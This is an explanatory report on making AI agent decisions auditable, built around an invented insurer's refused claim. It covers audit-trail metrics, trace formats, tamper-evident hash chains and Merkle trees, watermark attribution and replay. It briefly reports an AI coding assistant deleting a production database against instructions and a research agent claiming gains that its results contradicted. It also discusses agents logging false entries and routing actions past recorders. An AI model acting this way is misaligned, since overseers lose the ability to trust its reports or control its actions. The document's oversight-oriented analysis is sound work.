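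Policy checkability measures whether an auditor can tell from the record if each rule was followed. The insurer has six rules that a program could check, and an auditor can decide four of them. The insurer followed three of these, since the exclusion was in the customer's policy on the night of the damage, the claim was below the €5,000 limit for refusals without a handler, and the letter named the exclusion. It broke the fourth because the letter did not tell the customer how to object, but the rule still counts as decidable because the record shows the violation. The auditor can't decide the other two. One allows photographs to go only to services that the insurer has vetted, and the log lacks the handover. The other requires changes to the agent's instructions to be approved by someone other than the person who requested them, and the log does not name the approver.

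Responsibility attribution measures whether each action can be traced back from whatever carried it out to whoever authorised it. For the purchase of a weather report, the chain runs from the damage-assessment agent to the claims agent to the head of claims, who authorised the claims agent to work on refusals, but the log names only the damage-assessment agent. Actions missing from the log also lower the score, so it can't exceed 0.75 here, however good the other nine entries are.

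The insurer keeps its log in an ordinary database, the lowest level on the integrity scale, below append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. The other four scores depend on this one, because an employee could add an approval to the log after the complaint arrives.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when every metric reaches its threshold, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. They leave the thresholds to each deployer and give no guidance on setting them. Their argument that five conditions are enough is informal, and they acknowledge that other kinds of agent, such as robots, might need more.

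### Why one missing field can defeat a large log

Two weeks before the refusal, the insurer changed the agent's instructions. Its record of the change contains the new text, the name of the manager who requested it, and the entry "approved, 16:40", but not the name of the approver. An auditor therefore can't use the record to check that someone other than the requester approved the change, as the rule requires.

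An auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if every field the rule requires is recorded in at least one of the steps that bear on it. If one required field is missing from all those steps, the verdict is "undecidable". The proof takes a few lines, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. In practice, it means that logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. The insurer could log ten million more and still be unable to show who approved the change.

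The proposition depends on what "required" means. Suppose the rule also said that approval must come before release, and the record showed a release at 15:00 and an approval at 16:40. An auditor would know that the insurer had broken the rule without knowing who gave the approval. A field may therefore be needed to prove compliance even though some violations can be proved without it. This puts the insurer at a disadvantage, because it will usually be the one trying to prove that it complied.

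All six of the insurer's rules are also structural, meaning a program can check them from recorded fields. The customer's complaint is that the leak was not gradual. No field settles whether it was, so even a perfect score for policy checkability would leave that question open. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules and list harder, non-structural rules as an open problem.

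The company can't repair most of these gaps afterwards. If no trace of the approver's name exists, no analysis can recover it. Authorship can sometimes be recovered from the text itself. Nian and one co-author, working with a different team, developed a method that hides faint statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an investigator can later identify which agent wrote which passage. In one test with all agent names removed, it attributed between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent correctly, against at most 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. The method might help to establish that the damage-assessment agent wrote a certain sentence, but not whether anyone had vetted it.

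Recording actions as they happen seems to take little computing time by comparison. Members of the same group built a tool called Aegis that intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool's name, its full arguments, the output, the time and whether the call went ahead. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which would add about a tenth of a second to the claims agent's 12 actions. The language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis records which component made a call but not the full chain behind it. Nian and colleagues also note that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited any deployed system.

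### Events before the decision

The missing approval was given on 26 January 2026 and the refusal came on 10 February, so a log of the agent's run could not have contained the approval. Ojewale and colleagues cover this earlier history, from the choice of a model to its operation, and specify what to record at each stage.

The insurer chose its language model in October 2025. Ojewale and colleagues treat choosing a model as a decision that needs its own record, because the buyer takes on the model's limitations and licence terms. The entry should identify the exact release and its source, the provider's documentation the buyer relied on, the intended and excluded uses, and the person who owns the system. If the entry were only "We use a leading language model", nobody could use it to check whether the provider had advised against judging damage from photographs.

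The insurer adapted the model through instructions and tools, so it needs to record a version number for every set of instructions, document index, tool description and safety rule, and a name and time for every change. The change of 26 January, for example, introduced the target of reducing payouts for gradual damage by 8 per cent. Without a version history, an investigator in March would see the current instructions and have no reason to suspect that December's were different. If the insurer had trained the model further on past claims, it would also need to record the version and origin of that data and who permitted its use.

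A test record should include what the test covered as well as the score. Suppose that in November the agent agreed with experienced handlers on 96 per cent of 1,500 old claims, and that only 30 of those claims involved burst pipes. The agent disagreed with the handlers on 60 claims, so it could have got every burst-pipe claim wrong and still scored 96 per cent. Whoever signed off the agent should have seen both the score and the number of burst-pipe claims, and the record should show whether they did.

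Ojewale and colleagues separate human decisions into three types of event. An approval permits something, such as refusals of up to €5,000 without a handler. A waiver suspends a normal control for a limited time or purpose. For example, the insurer usually has a second person read refusal letters, but it waived that step for the agent until 31 March. A waiver without an end date can become the normal procedure unnoticed. An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, such as that the licence allows this use. Each event needs an owner, a reason, a scope and references to supporting documents.

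The deployment record shows which version went live, for which customers, with which settings, and who could change it or roll it back. If the agent was still in a pilot limited to claims under €2,000, the refusal of a €4,200 claim was outside its approved scope, whatever the photographs showed. Records made after launch cover monitoring results, complaints and repairs, including who examined each problem and what they decided.

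Nian and colleagues object that this scheme follows the life of a model but leaves out events within an agent's run, such as tool calls, retries and handovers. The two schemes can be combined fairly easily, since this one covers the months before the refusal and Nian and colleagues' covers the 24 seconds it took. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small software library to show that their trail is feasible, but have not yet studied whether auditors or developers find it useful.

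They also say that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If refusals rose after 26 January, the trail would show that the new target came first, but not that it caused the rise, because hard frost in the same fortnight could have changed the mix of claims.

### A model decision record

This decision record for the refused claim links the run to its history. It shows what the insurer should have kept, including the items missing from its actual log.

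| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Claim refused in full, €4,200, 10 February 2026, 09:14:31 | Which outcome is in dispute |
| Inputs | Claim form, photographs 1 to 6, note about damp from 2023, weather report, each in the version the agent received | What the agent had available |
| Rule applied | Gradual-damage exclusion, in the wording in force on 9 February 2026 | Whether the exclusion covered this customer |
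| System | Claims agent 4.2, with the exact release of the provider's model | Which other claims the same version handled |
| Instructions and settings | Instruction set 31, including the 8 per cent target | What the insurer asked the agent to do |
| Change approval | Requested by the claims manager, approved by the head of compliance, 26 January | Whether a second person approved the change |
| Tests | November test, 1,500 claims, 30 with burst pipes | What the insurer knew about the agent's weaknesses |
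| Authority | Approval for refusals up to €5,000; waiver of second reading until 31 March | Whether the agent acted within its limits |
| Actions | All 12, with arguments, results and times, including the blocked letter and the filter's reason | How the agent reached the final letter |
| Delegation chain | For each action, every agent and service back to the head of claims | Who set each step in motion |
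| Human review | None before dispatch | Whether a person read the claim |
| Stated reason | "Staining in photographs 2 and 4 suggests a leak of several weeks" (the agent's own statement) | What the insurer must defend |
| Effect | Letter sent, payment set to zero, file closed | What the insurer must undo if it was wrong |
| Answerable person | Head of claims | Who must explain the refusal |
| Contestation | Reference number, address for new evidence, name of the reviewing team | Whether the customer had a way to object |
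| Integrity | Cryptographic link to the previous record | Whether anyone changed the entry later |

Software can fill in most of this paperwork, which would otherwise be a lot for a 24-second decision. The tests, approvals and instructions are the same for thousands of claims, so each record needs only a reference to them. Ojewale and colleagues make such references with shared identifiers for models, datasets and deployments. The insurer would record the approval of 26 January once and cite it in the record of every refusal made under instruction set 31.

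This report adds the contestation entry to what the two papers list. An auditor could reach a verdict without it, but the customer needs it.

Photographs of someone's kitchen are personal data, and copying them into every log would create a privacy problem. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping descriptive data and redacted summaries in the audit trail, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. But redaction can remove a field that a rule requires. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but have no tested way to resolve it, so the insurer would have to decide field by field what to redact.

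### What PROV and OpenTelemetry capture

Companies can use two existing standards for parts of this, although neither was designed for decisions made by AI agents.

In 2013 the web standards body W3C published PROV, a vocabulary for describing where something came from. It has three main categories. Entities are things, such as the photographs and the letter. Activities are events that use or produce entities, such as drafting. Agents, in PROV's sense, are whoever or whatever bears responsibility, so the term covers the head of claims as well as the software. Using PROV's standard relations between these categories, the insurer could record that the drafting used six photographs and a weather report, that it generated the letter, and that the letter is attributed to claims agent 4.2.

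Suppose the weather report showed a hard frost on the night of 9 February, which makes a burst pipe more likely. The PROV record would show that the agent used the report, but not that the report counts against the refusal. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, proposes nine relations for describing an agent's run. Two of them, "support" and "contradict", have no equivalent in PROV because they compare the content of two items, whereas PROV describes how items were produced.

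In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the records that AI research agents leave. They describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its experiment was meant to reduce the computing cost of training a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy and cost both rose, but the finished manuscript still claimed improved efficiency. A complete record of the runs would contain the cost figures, but without a link from the claim to the measurement that should support it, a reader has to find the contradiction unaided.

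OpenTelemetry is an open standard that engineers use to follow a request through many pieces of software. It divides the record of a request, called a trace, into spans, each a timed piece of work. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the details of model calls, agent steps and errors, so engineers can combine logs from different companies' products. For the refused claim, the spans would show which steps ran, in what order, for how long and inside which larger step.

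*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that the OpenTelemetry conventions do not require an entry for the policy behind an action, the permission for it, or the state of affairs afterwards. A company can add these as its own attributes. An insurer that adopts OpenTelemetry without adding them may have an excellent record of the 24 seconds that does not mention the €5,000 limit.

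### A pilot test on six trace formats

In July 2025 an AI coding assistant on Replit, a platform for writing and running software, deleted a customer's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The loss was obvious, but it was harder to establish what authority the assistant had, which policy applied, and why it went ahead. Since the deletion succeeded, the assistant's access evidently allowed what its instructions forbade. A useful record would have to show both the access and the instructions.

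Solozobov used this incident as a point of comparison in a pilot study of six formats that AI products use to record what agents do. For each format, he used software to classify seven properties of a decision as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, missing, or hidden (the information exists in principle, but an outsider can't inspect it).

| Property of the decision | Formats with full recovery (of 6) | Partial | Missing or hidden | Replit, from public reports |
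|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 | Partial |
| Policy applied | 3 | 0 | 3 | Missing |
| Operator's identity | 5 | 0 | 1 | Full |
| Authority to act | 5 | 0 | 1 | Missing |
| Model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 | Hidden |
| Action taken | 6 | 0 | 0 | Full |
| State afterwards | 3 | 1 | 2 | Partial |

Scores were out of seven, with one point for each full recovery and half a point for each partial recovery. Amazon's Bedrock Agents and OpenAI's Agents SDK each scored six, or 85.7 per cent. LangSmith, a monitoring product, and Anthropic's format for tool use each scored five, or 71.4 per cent. OpenTelemetry's generative AI format, as exported by Google's Vertex Agent Engine, scored three, or 42.9 per cent. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, also scored three.

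None of the formats exposed the model's reasoning, so none could score above 85.7 per cent. Some of these products record steps labelled as reasoning or orchestration, but Solozobov did not count them because they show which tool the system selected, not the deliberation that led to the choice.

Records with equal totals can also have different gaps. LangSmith's example lacked the state afterwards, while Anthropic's lacked the policy applied. An insurer could recover the state afterwards from its payment system, but it could not recover the policy applied if nothing else recorded which exclusion the agent had relied on.

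The percentages deserve little weight. Solozobov was the only annotator, and he also created the list of properties and the software. For each format he used one example, a handmade demonstration with placeholder data that came with the software, rather than a trace from a system in real use. A low score may mean that the format can't carry the information, that the software didn't read it, or that the example left it out, and the study can't separate these. He states that the study does not rank the vendors. He reconstructed the Replit column from public reports, so it shows what an outsider could establish, not what Replit's own logs contained.

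The pilot shows that a trace can contain the full action but omit the rule behind it, as three of the six examples did. It can't show how often that happens in practice. Solozobov plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per format.

### Why a list of steps does not show what depended on what

Suppose the insurer fixes all these gaps, and the customer's lawyer suspects that the old note about damp in a different room led to the refusal. The log, like any ordinary trace, shows only that the agent opened the note before it wrote the letter.

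Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that an agent may use a file it produced many steps earlier, while two neighbouring steps may be unrelated. Their prototype, AgentTrails, tries to recover the connections between steps from an ordinary log. It collects identifying details from each step's output, such as file names, record numbers and web addresses, and links that step to any later step whose instructions contain one of them. It also records weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as possible links. A language model then suggests corrections, and the software accepts only those that refer to real items and respect the order of events. The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a reader can see which ones rest on an exact match.

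In one physics task, the graph showed that several independent quantities went into a single constant, which was then used in two separate energy calculations. These related steps could be far apart in the raw log. The method would also work for parts of the insurance claim. For example, if the weather query contained the postcode from the claim form, the software could link the query to the form exactly.

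Wu and colleagues' system would probably miss the disputed connection, because the letter refers to staining in two photographs and contains no identifier from the note about damp. At best, the word "damp" might produce a possible link. Wu and colleagues describe the system as preliminary and its first results as promising. They have annotated ten traces by hand, with 234 links, but a full evaluation is still under way.

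Wang and colleagues explain why this link is so hard to establish. Software can record the agent opening the note as it happens. But whether the refusal depended on the note is a question about what would have happened without it, so someone has to infer the answer, for example by running the case again with the note removed. Someone also has to read the note to judge whether it justified the refusal, because a note about the wrong room could have caused the refusal without supporting it.

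An agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence of why it acted than they seem. Wang and colleagues class them as declarations by the agent, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on something it never mentions. The decision record therefore labels the sentence about photographs 2 and 4 as the agent's own statement. The same caution would apply to the model's reasoning if the six formats in Solozobov's pilot had included it.

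More detailed logging helps when it lets a reviewer answer a new question. Wang and colleagues distinguish several levels of detail, from a whole run down to single tool calls, the values passed to a tool, individual claims in the output, and single words or fragments of words. Recording the values passed to the weather service would show whether the agent asked about the right night. Linking each claim in the letter to a photograph would give a reviewer something specific to check. Recording every word fragment mostly makes the log longer. If the agent produces 5,000 fragments per claim, 2,000 claims a day would generate ten million entries. A reviewer still couldn't tell from those entries who approved instruction set 31, or whether the agent would have paid the claim without the note about damp.

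A record of what the agent had available is less ambitious but still useful, because an auditor can use it to rule out possible influences. If the software logs everything the agent received before it wrote the letter, and the note is not in the log, the note did not influence that run. Finding the note in the log would show only that it might have.

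## How can an auditor know that the record is complete and unaltered?

When the log has no entry for the note about damp, an auditor can rule the note out only if the software would have recorded it and nobody has since removed the entry. Cryptography can expose a removed entry, but it can't show that the software made every entry it should have. The invented insurer can't show that either condition holds, because it keeps its log in an ordinary database that an administrator can edit.

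### Linking records with hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an input they can't guess.

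In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it. With H as the hash function, the hash of record number i is:

`h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))`

Here are three records from the refused claim, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:07, agent opens the claim file | none | 7c1e |
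| 2 | 09:14:22, filter blocks the first letter | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 09:14:31, agent sends the second letter | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the blocked letter and changes record 2 to "filter passes the first letter". The edited record's hash is e36a, but record 3 still contains b940 as the hash of its predecessor, so the two no longer match. The employee can overwrite b940 with e36a, but that changes record 3's hash from 2fd8 to 51c7 and moves the mismatch to record 4. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with another record also creates a mismatch.

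If someone deletes records from the end of a hash chain, checking the hashes does not reveal it, because the remaining records still match. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format for AI agents that ends each run with a closing record, which contains the number of records and a hash covering the whole run. A run without a closing record is therefore suspect. The format also requires software to write every record in one standard form before hashing it, since the same facts in a different order would give a different hash. The proposal is one person's draft, which expires on 29 September 2026, and has not been adopted as a standard.

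### Why a company could rebuild its own chain

The employee could hide the edit by recalculating every hash from the edited record onward. By Sharif's estimates, putting a record in standard form and hashing it takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At 12 records a claim, the insurer writes 24,000 records a day, or about 8.8 million a year. Rebuilding a year's chain would take around 16 minutes, and the rebuilt chain would pass every check.

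Digital signatures make this harder. The signer uses a secret key to sign a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A database administrator without the secret key can't sign a rebuilt chain, but the insurer's management can have it signed again with the company's key. An auditor therefore still needs to ask who holds the key, even though signed records are at the top of the integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use. They also point out that a signature can't show whether a record was changed before it was signed. If the insurer first signed its February log on 1 March, someone could have altered the refusal before then.

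Someone outside the company has to hold an earlier hash to prevent an undetected rebuild. The insurer could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every midnight, or publish it. This checkpoint is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about any customer. If an employee edited the refusal in March, the rebuilt chain would give a different hash for midnight on 10 February, and the auditor's copy would expose the change. The employee could still have rewritten the record undetected before that first midnight, so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for tampering.

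*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system for logs kept by a company that nobody trusts. The company issues a signed checkpoint after every event, and whoever submitted the event immediately passes the checkpoint to auditors. The design depends on at least one auditor being honest and on audits taking place. If the company knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, it can tamper with the records behind that checkpoint.

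A dishonest insurer could also keep two chains and send checkpoints from one to its regulator and from the other to the customer's lawyer. Each chain would look intact to the person checking it. The regulator and the lawyer would detect this only by comparing checkpoints, which is a good reason to publish checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain is slow. To confirm that the refusal is among the records behind a checkpoint, an auditor has to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one hash remains at the top, the root. The insurer publishes the root as its checkpoint. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

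```
                  root
             /            \
         h1-4              h5-8
        /    \            /    \
     h1-2    h3-4      h5-6    h7-8
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4    h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose the refusal is record 3. The customer's lawyer computes its hash, h3, from a copy. The insurer supplies three other hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The lawyer combines h3 with h4 to get h3-4, combines that with h1-2 to get h1-4, and combines that with h5-8 to get the root. If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the log when the insurer published the root. The lawyer can do this check, called an inclusion proof, without seeing any other customer's claim.

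A proof for a log of eight records needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, about 44 days' worth for the insurer, therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach reported that for a log of 80 million events, their prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it would have added the insurer's daily records in about 14 seconds on 2009 hardware.

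A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the insurer published one root, h1-4, when the log held four records and another when it held eight. A witness who kept the first root needs only h5-8 from the insurer. The witness combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If someone had altered record 3, the new root would have been computed from a different h1-4, and the insurer could not find a value for h5-8 that combined with the old h1-4 to produce the new root.

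The proof is longer when the older log does not exactly fill one half of the tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example in which a log grows from three records to seven and the proof takes four hashes. For 1,048,576 records, the proof never takes more than 21 hashes.

Their specification, RFC 9162, applies these trees to the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Public logs let website owners notice certificates that nobody should have issued. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt. If the log's operator can't later prove that the log includes the certificate, the receipt is evidence against the operator. An insurer could put a similar receipt in every refusal letter. If the record later disappeared, the customer could prove that the insurer had promised to keep it.

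The specification has only experimental status. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a log's operator can evade the specification's checks by showing different people different versions of the log, and they leave the remedy to other work.

### What a perfect log can still get wrong

A log can be unaltered and still be false or incomplete. If the agent writes its own log and enters "examined photographs 1 to 6" after opening only two, the hash chain preserves the false entry. If the agent never records its search of old claims, no hash is missing. Crosby and Wallach accept that whoever submits events can submit garbage, and that insiders may try to act without leaving an entry.

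The recorder should therefore sit outside the agent, where its actions take effect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and all their tools, which checks each call against a policy and logs the call with the decision. At the insurer, only the gateway would have the password to the letter service, so the agent could not send a refusal without going through it. The gateway would record the letter itself, not the agent's description of it. It would also record that the agent downloaded two photographs, and an auditor could compare this with the agent's claim to have examined six.

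Some actions may still bypass the recorder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checks on tool calls inside an agent's software framework may not cover every way a program can run. For example, if the insurer lets the agent write and run its own scripts, a script could contact the weather service directly, and the log would show only that a script ran. The insurer would also have to block that direct connection.

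An auditor can test for omissions by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps. If the postal company billed the insurer for 61 refusal letters on a day when the log shows 60, one letter was not logged. Outside records also help the auditor check times, since an agent that controls its own clock can log false ones. The test works only for actions that leave a trace elsewhere, and a search of the insurer's own old claims might not leave one.

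*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) found that adding evidence that followed the task from one agent to the next made it substantially easier to find the agent at fault after an incident. More recorders do not by themselves show which events caused which, and neither does an ordinary trace.

A gateway can prove that a letter blaming a slow leak went out at 09:14:31, but the pipe may still have burst overnight.

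### What outside recording costs

Aegis, the tool that intercepts calls before they run, is the main evidence that this is practical. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 95 per cent of calls delayed by no more than 14.7 milliseconds and 99 per cent by no more than 23.1. These figures cover intercepting the call, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it and applying the policy. Hashing takes up a tiny part of the time such work needs. A separate system, *Governed MCP* (2026), took 0.73 microseconds, less than a thousandth of a millisecond, to write a hash-chained entry. Signing is slower, at one to two milliseconds by Sharif's estimate.

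Aegis also blocks calls that look dangerous or holds them for a person to review. It stopped all 48 attacks in a test set, but the set was small and hand-picked, and the result doesn't show how Aegis would fare against an attacker who had studied it. Aegis also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). At that rate, the insurer's 24,000 daily calls would produce 288 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 24 hours of work a day, or three full-time employees. The insurer's calls may be easier or harder to classify than those in the test, so the real number of false alarms could be quite different.

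This drawback comes from blocking calls rather than recording them. An insurer that wanted only the evidence could log every call and let it through, but it would then be unable to stop a harmful one.

### What an investigator can recover without logs

Sometimes no log was kept, or the text has been separated from it. A handler might paste the agents' assessment of the kitchen floor into an email, and a year later only the email remains. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for this case, implicit execution tracing, which hides signals in each agent's text.

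A language model chooses each word fragment according to a set of probabilities. One method gives every agent a secret key and shifts these probabilities slightly in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor with a register of the keys moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every agent's pattern, and looks for the points where the best match changes. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of word fragments to the right agent. The figure was 74.4 to 83.3 per cent for two existing watermarking methods adapted to the task, and below 33 per cent for language models guessing from the text alone. The hidden signal had no significant effect on the accuracy of the agents' answers to two sets of arithmetic and school maths problems.

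Finding out which agent caused a failure is harder than finding out which one wrote a passage. The researchers tested the method on transcripts of failed runs in which people had already marked the agent at fault. With the transcripts intact, software using it named the right agent in 33.13 to 54.16 per cent of cases, depending on how it searched. When the researchers removed the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21.51 and 24.45 per cent. Without the hidden signal, the same searches did far worse on these transcripts, but they had little chance of succeeding because nothing else identified the agents.

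An investigator relying on these results would fail to identify the right agent more than three times in four. The results might suggest where to look first, but they are much too weak for deciding who should pay. The method also has to be in place before the text is generated, and it depends on every agent applying its own key honestly. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the researchers did not consider forgery. The insurer might be unable to use the method at all, because it runs its agent on another company's model and may not have access to the model's probabilities.

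### Deleting personal data from a permanent record

A log that exposes every deletion conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. If the customer makes a valid request to erase the photographs of the kitchen, the insurer must either break the hash chain by removing them or breach that duty by keeping them. Several techniques ease the conflict, but none fully resolves it.

The insurer can keep only hashes in the log and store the photographs elsewhere. Sharif's draft requires this for everything an agent receives or produces. The insurer can then delete the photographs without changing the chain. But a hash doesn't hide data that someone can guess. An eight-digit policy number has 100 million possible values, and a computer that tries one every 0.01 milliseconds could get through them all in about 17 minutes. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, provided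 the insurer stores the random number with the original and deletes both. The draft tells companies to treat hashed personal data as data that an erasure request can cover.

Deletion also takes evidence away from the auditor. A hash of photograph 2 can't show whether the stain looked old. If the customer kept the original file, the auditor can hash it to confirm that it is the one the agent received, but a copy compressed by a messaging app won't match.

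Backups are another difficulty, since the photographs may be on dozens of tapes and servers. The insurer can encrypt each claim's files with a separate key and put only the hash of the encrypted version in the log. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, and the chain can still be verified. But copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) observed in *Vanish*, a paper on self-destructing data, that web services copy and archive personal data, often without the person's knowledge. The company behind the damage-assessment agent, for instance, might have kept the photographs. Nobody can prove that every copy of the key is gone, either. An insurer could also destroy a key to hide a bad decision and claim that it did so to protect privacy.

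Sometimes the personal data is already in the log entry. Sharif proposes replacing such an entry with a "tombstone", a marker that keeps the original time and position and gives the reason for the deletion. Because the marker's content differs from the original, the next record's link no longer matches. The marker also stores the original hash so that checking software accepts the break. The auditor still has to trust that the insurer deleted the record for the stated reason. The draft's marker has fields for the reason and date of the deletion, but none for who approved it.

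Crosby and Wallach offer a stricter approach for routine deletion. The log keeper labels each event when it enters the log, for example with the date after which it may be deleted, and includes the labels in the tree's hashes. The insurer can later delete expired records and prove that it removed nothing else. The proof doesn't show that the labels were appropriate, so an insurer that gave refusals a retention period of one month could delete this one before the customer had time to challenge it, and still pass the check.

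## Can a recorded decision be repeated and explained?

Suppose the insurer gives the customer's lawyer a complete and unaltered account of the refusal on 10 February. She still may not be able to tell from it why the agent refused the claim, or whether it would do so again. If an auditor reran the claim 100 times and the agent refused it every time, the decision would be repeatable, but the auditor might still not know what in the file led to it. If the agent refused it 55 times and paid it 45 times, the account of the original run would be just as accurate, but the customer would have lost €4,200 more or less by chance.

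### Why the same claim can get a different answer

Software normally picks each word fragment at random, favouring fragments the language model rates as more probable. Engineers call this sampling, and they can switch it off by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable fragment. The same claim should then produce the same letter every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

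Horace He explained the main reason in September 2025 in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post for that AI company:

1. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
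2. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch. Chips divide up their sums differently for large and small batches, so the batch size affects the order of addition and therefore the rounding.
3. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The claim might share a batch with 60 other requests at 09:14 and with two at night, and the insurer would not know.
4. When two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes out on top. Each fragment depends on those before it, so the two texts may then go separate ways.

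A language model can answer the same prompt differently when the prompt is processed in a batch of a different size. Engineers often blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Horace He argued that a model writing an answer uses no operations that depend on this order. The same batch therefore gives the same result every time, and a provider can fix the problem by making the arithmetic independent of batch size.

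To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a version of the Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 fragments. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but in a claim the near tie might be between "gradual" and "sudden", and the choice of word could change the decision.

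The company then rewrote the relevant operations to keep the order of addition fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is still about 60 per cent longer than with the standard software. Much of the slowdown came from software not yet optimised for the purpose, so the gap may have narrowed since.

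Even this fix gives identical answers only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can change responses significantly. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the reasoning.

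### What the insurer would have to freeze

The model itself may also change, since a provider can update it without changing its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. Providers also retire models. The insurer could keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters for download. If the insurer can use a model only through the provider's servers, it depends on the provider to keep the old release running.

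An agent adds documents, tools and often a memory to a model. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing the computer's disk before and after each individual action. They found settings, tool definitions, skills, memory notes, a search index and session transcripts stored in different places. They also warn that identical inputs may not produce identical traces, because the agent's choice of tools depends on the model, its surroundings and a changing context. If the claims agent keeps notes on past claims, it may treat the same claim differently in the afternoon than in the morning.

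To replay the refusal, the insurer would need to freeze at least the following.

| What to freeze | For the refused claim |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact release, in a form that someone can still run |
| Sampling | The temperature and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices |
| Computing | The chips, the software versions, and either fixed-order arithmetic or the original batch size |
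| Instructions | Instruction set 31, the tool descriptions and the agent's own program code |
| Inputs | The claim form and photographs as the model received them, after any resizing and in the same order |
| Memory | The agent's notes and search index as they stood at 09:14:07 |
| Tool results | The policy text, the weather report, the damage-assessment agent's answer and the filter's reason for blocking the first letter |
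| Clock | The date and time that the agent received |

Most of these belong in the decision record, at least as references, but a reference is useless for replay once the item it points to no longer exists. The auditor should feed the stored tool results back to the agent instead of calling the tools again, since the weather service may have corrected its figures. The auditor must also disconnect the letter service, or the customer will get a second refusal. If the agent makes a tool call during the replay that it did not make on 10 February, there is no stored result to return, and the replay can't be exact from that point on.

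Few companies will manage all of this, and for many purposes they don't have to. By replaying a decision exactly, an auditor can check that the recorded model, instructions and inputs are enough to produce the letter. This would expose a record that contains the wrong instruction set, but it can't show how close the decision was. To estimate that, the auditor should restore the ordinary variation and run the claim many times. Even 100 runs give only a rough figure. If the agent refuses the claim 55 times, its long-run refusal rate probably lies between about 45 and 65 per cent, which would still be a good reason to send such claims to a handler.

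### What caused the refusal and what justified it

"Why did the agent refuse?" can be a question about causes or about justification. Under Wang and colleagues' distinction, evidence supports the refusal if it is a good reason to think the leak was slow, and it caused the refusal if the agent would have decided otherwise without it. The old note about damp may have caused the refusal without supporting it. A plumber's invoice from January that mentioned a drip under the sink would support the refusal even if the agent never opened it.

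An auditor can test whether an input caused the decision by rerunning the claim with only that input changed. Here are invented results for the kitchen floor.

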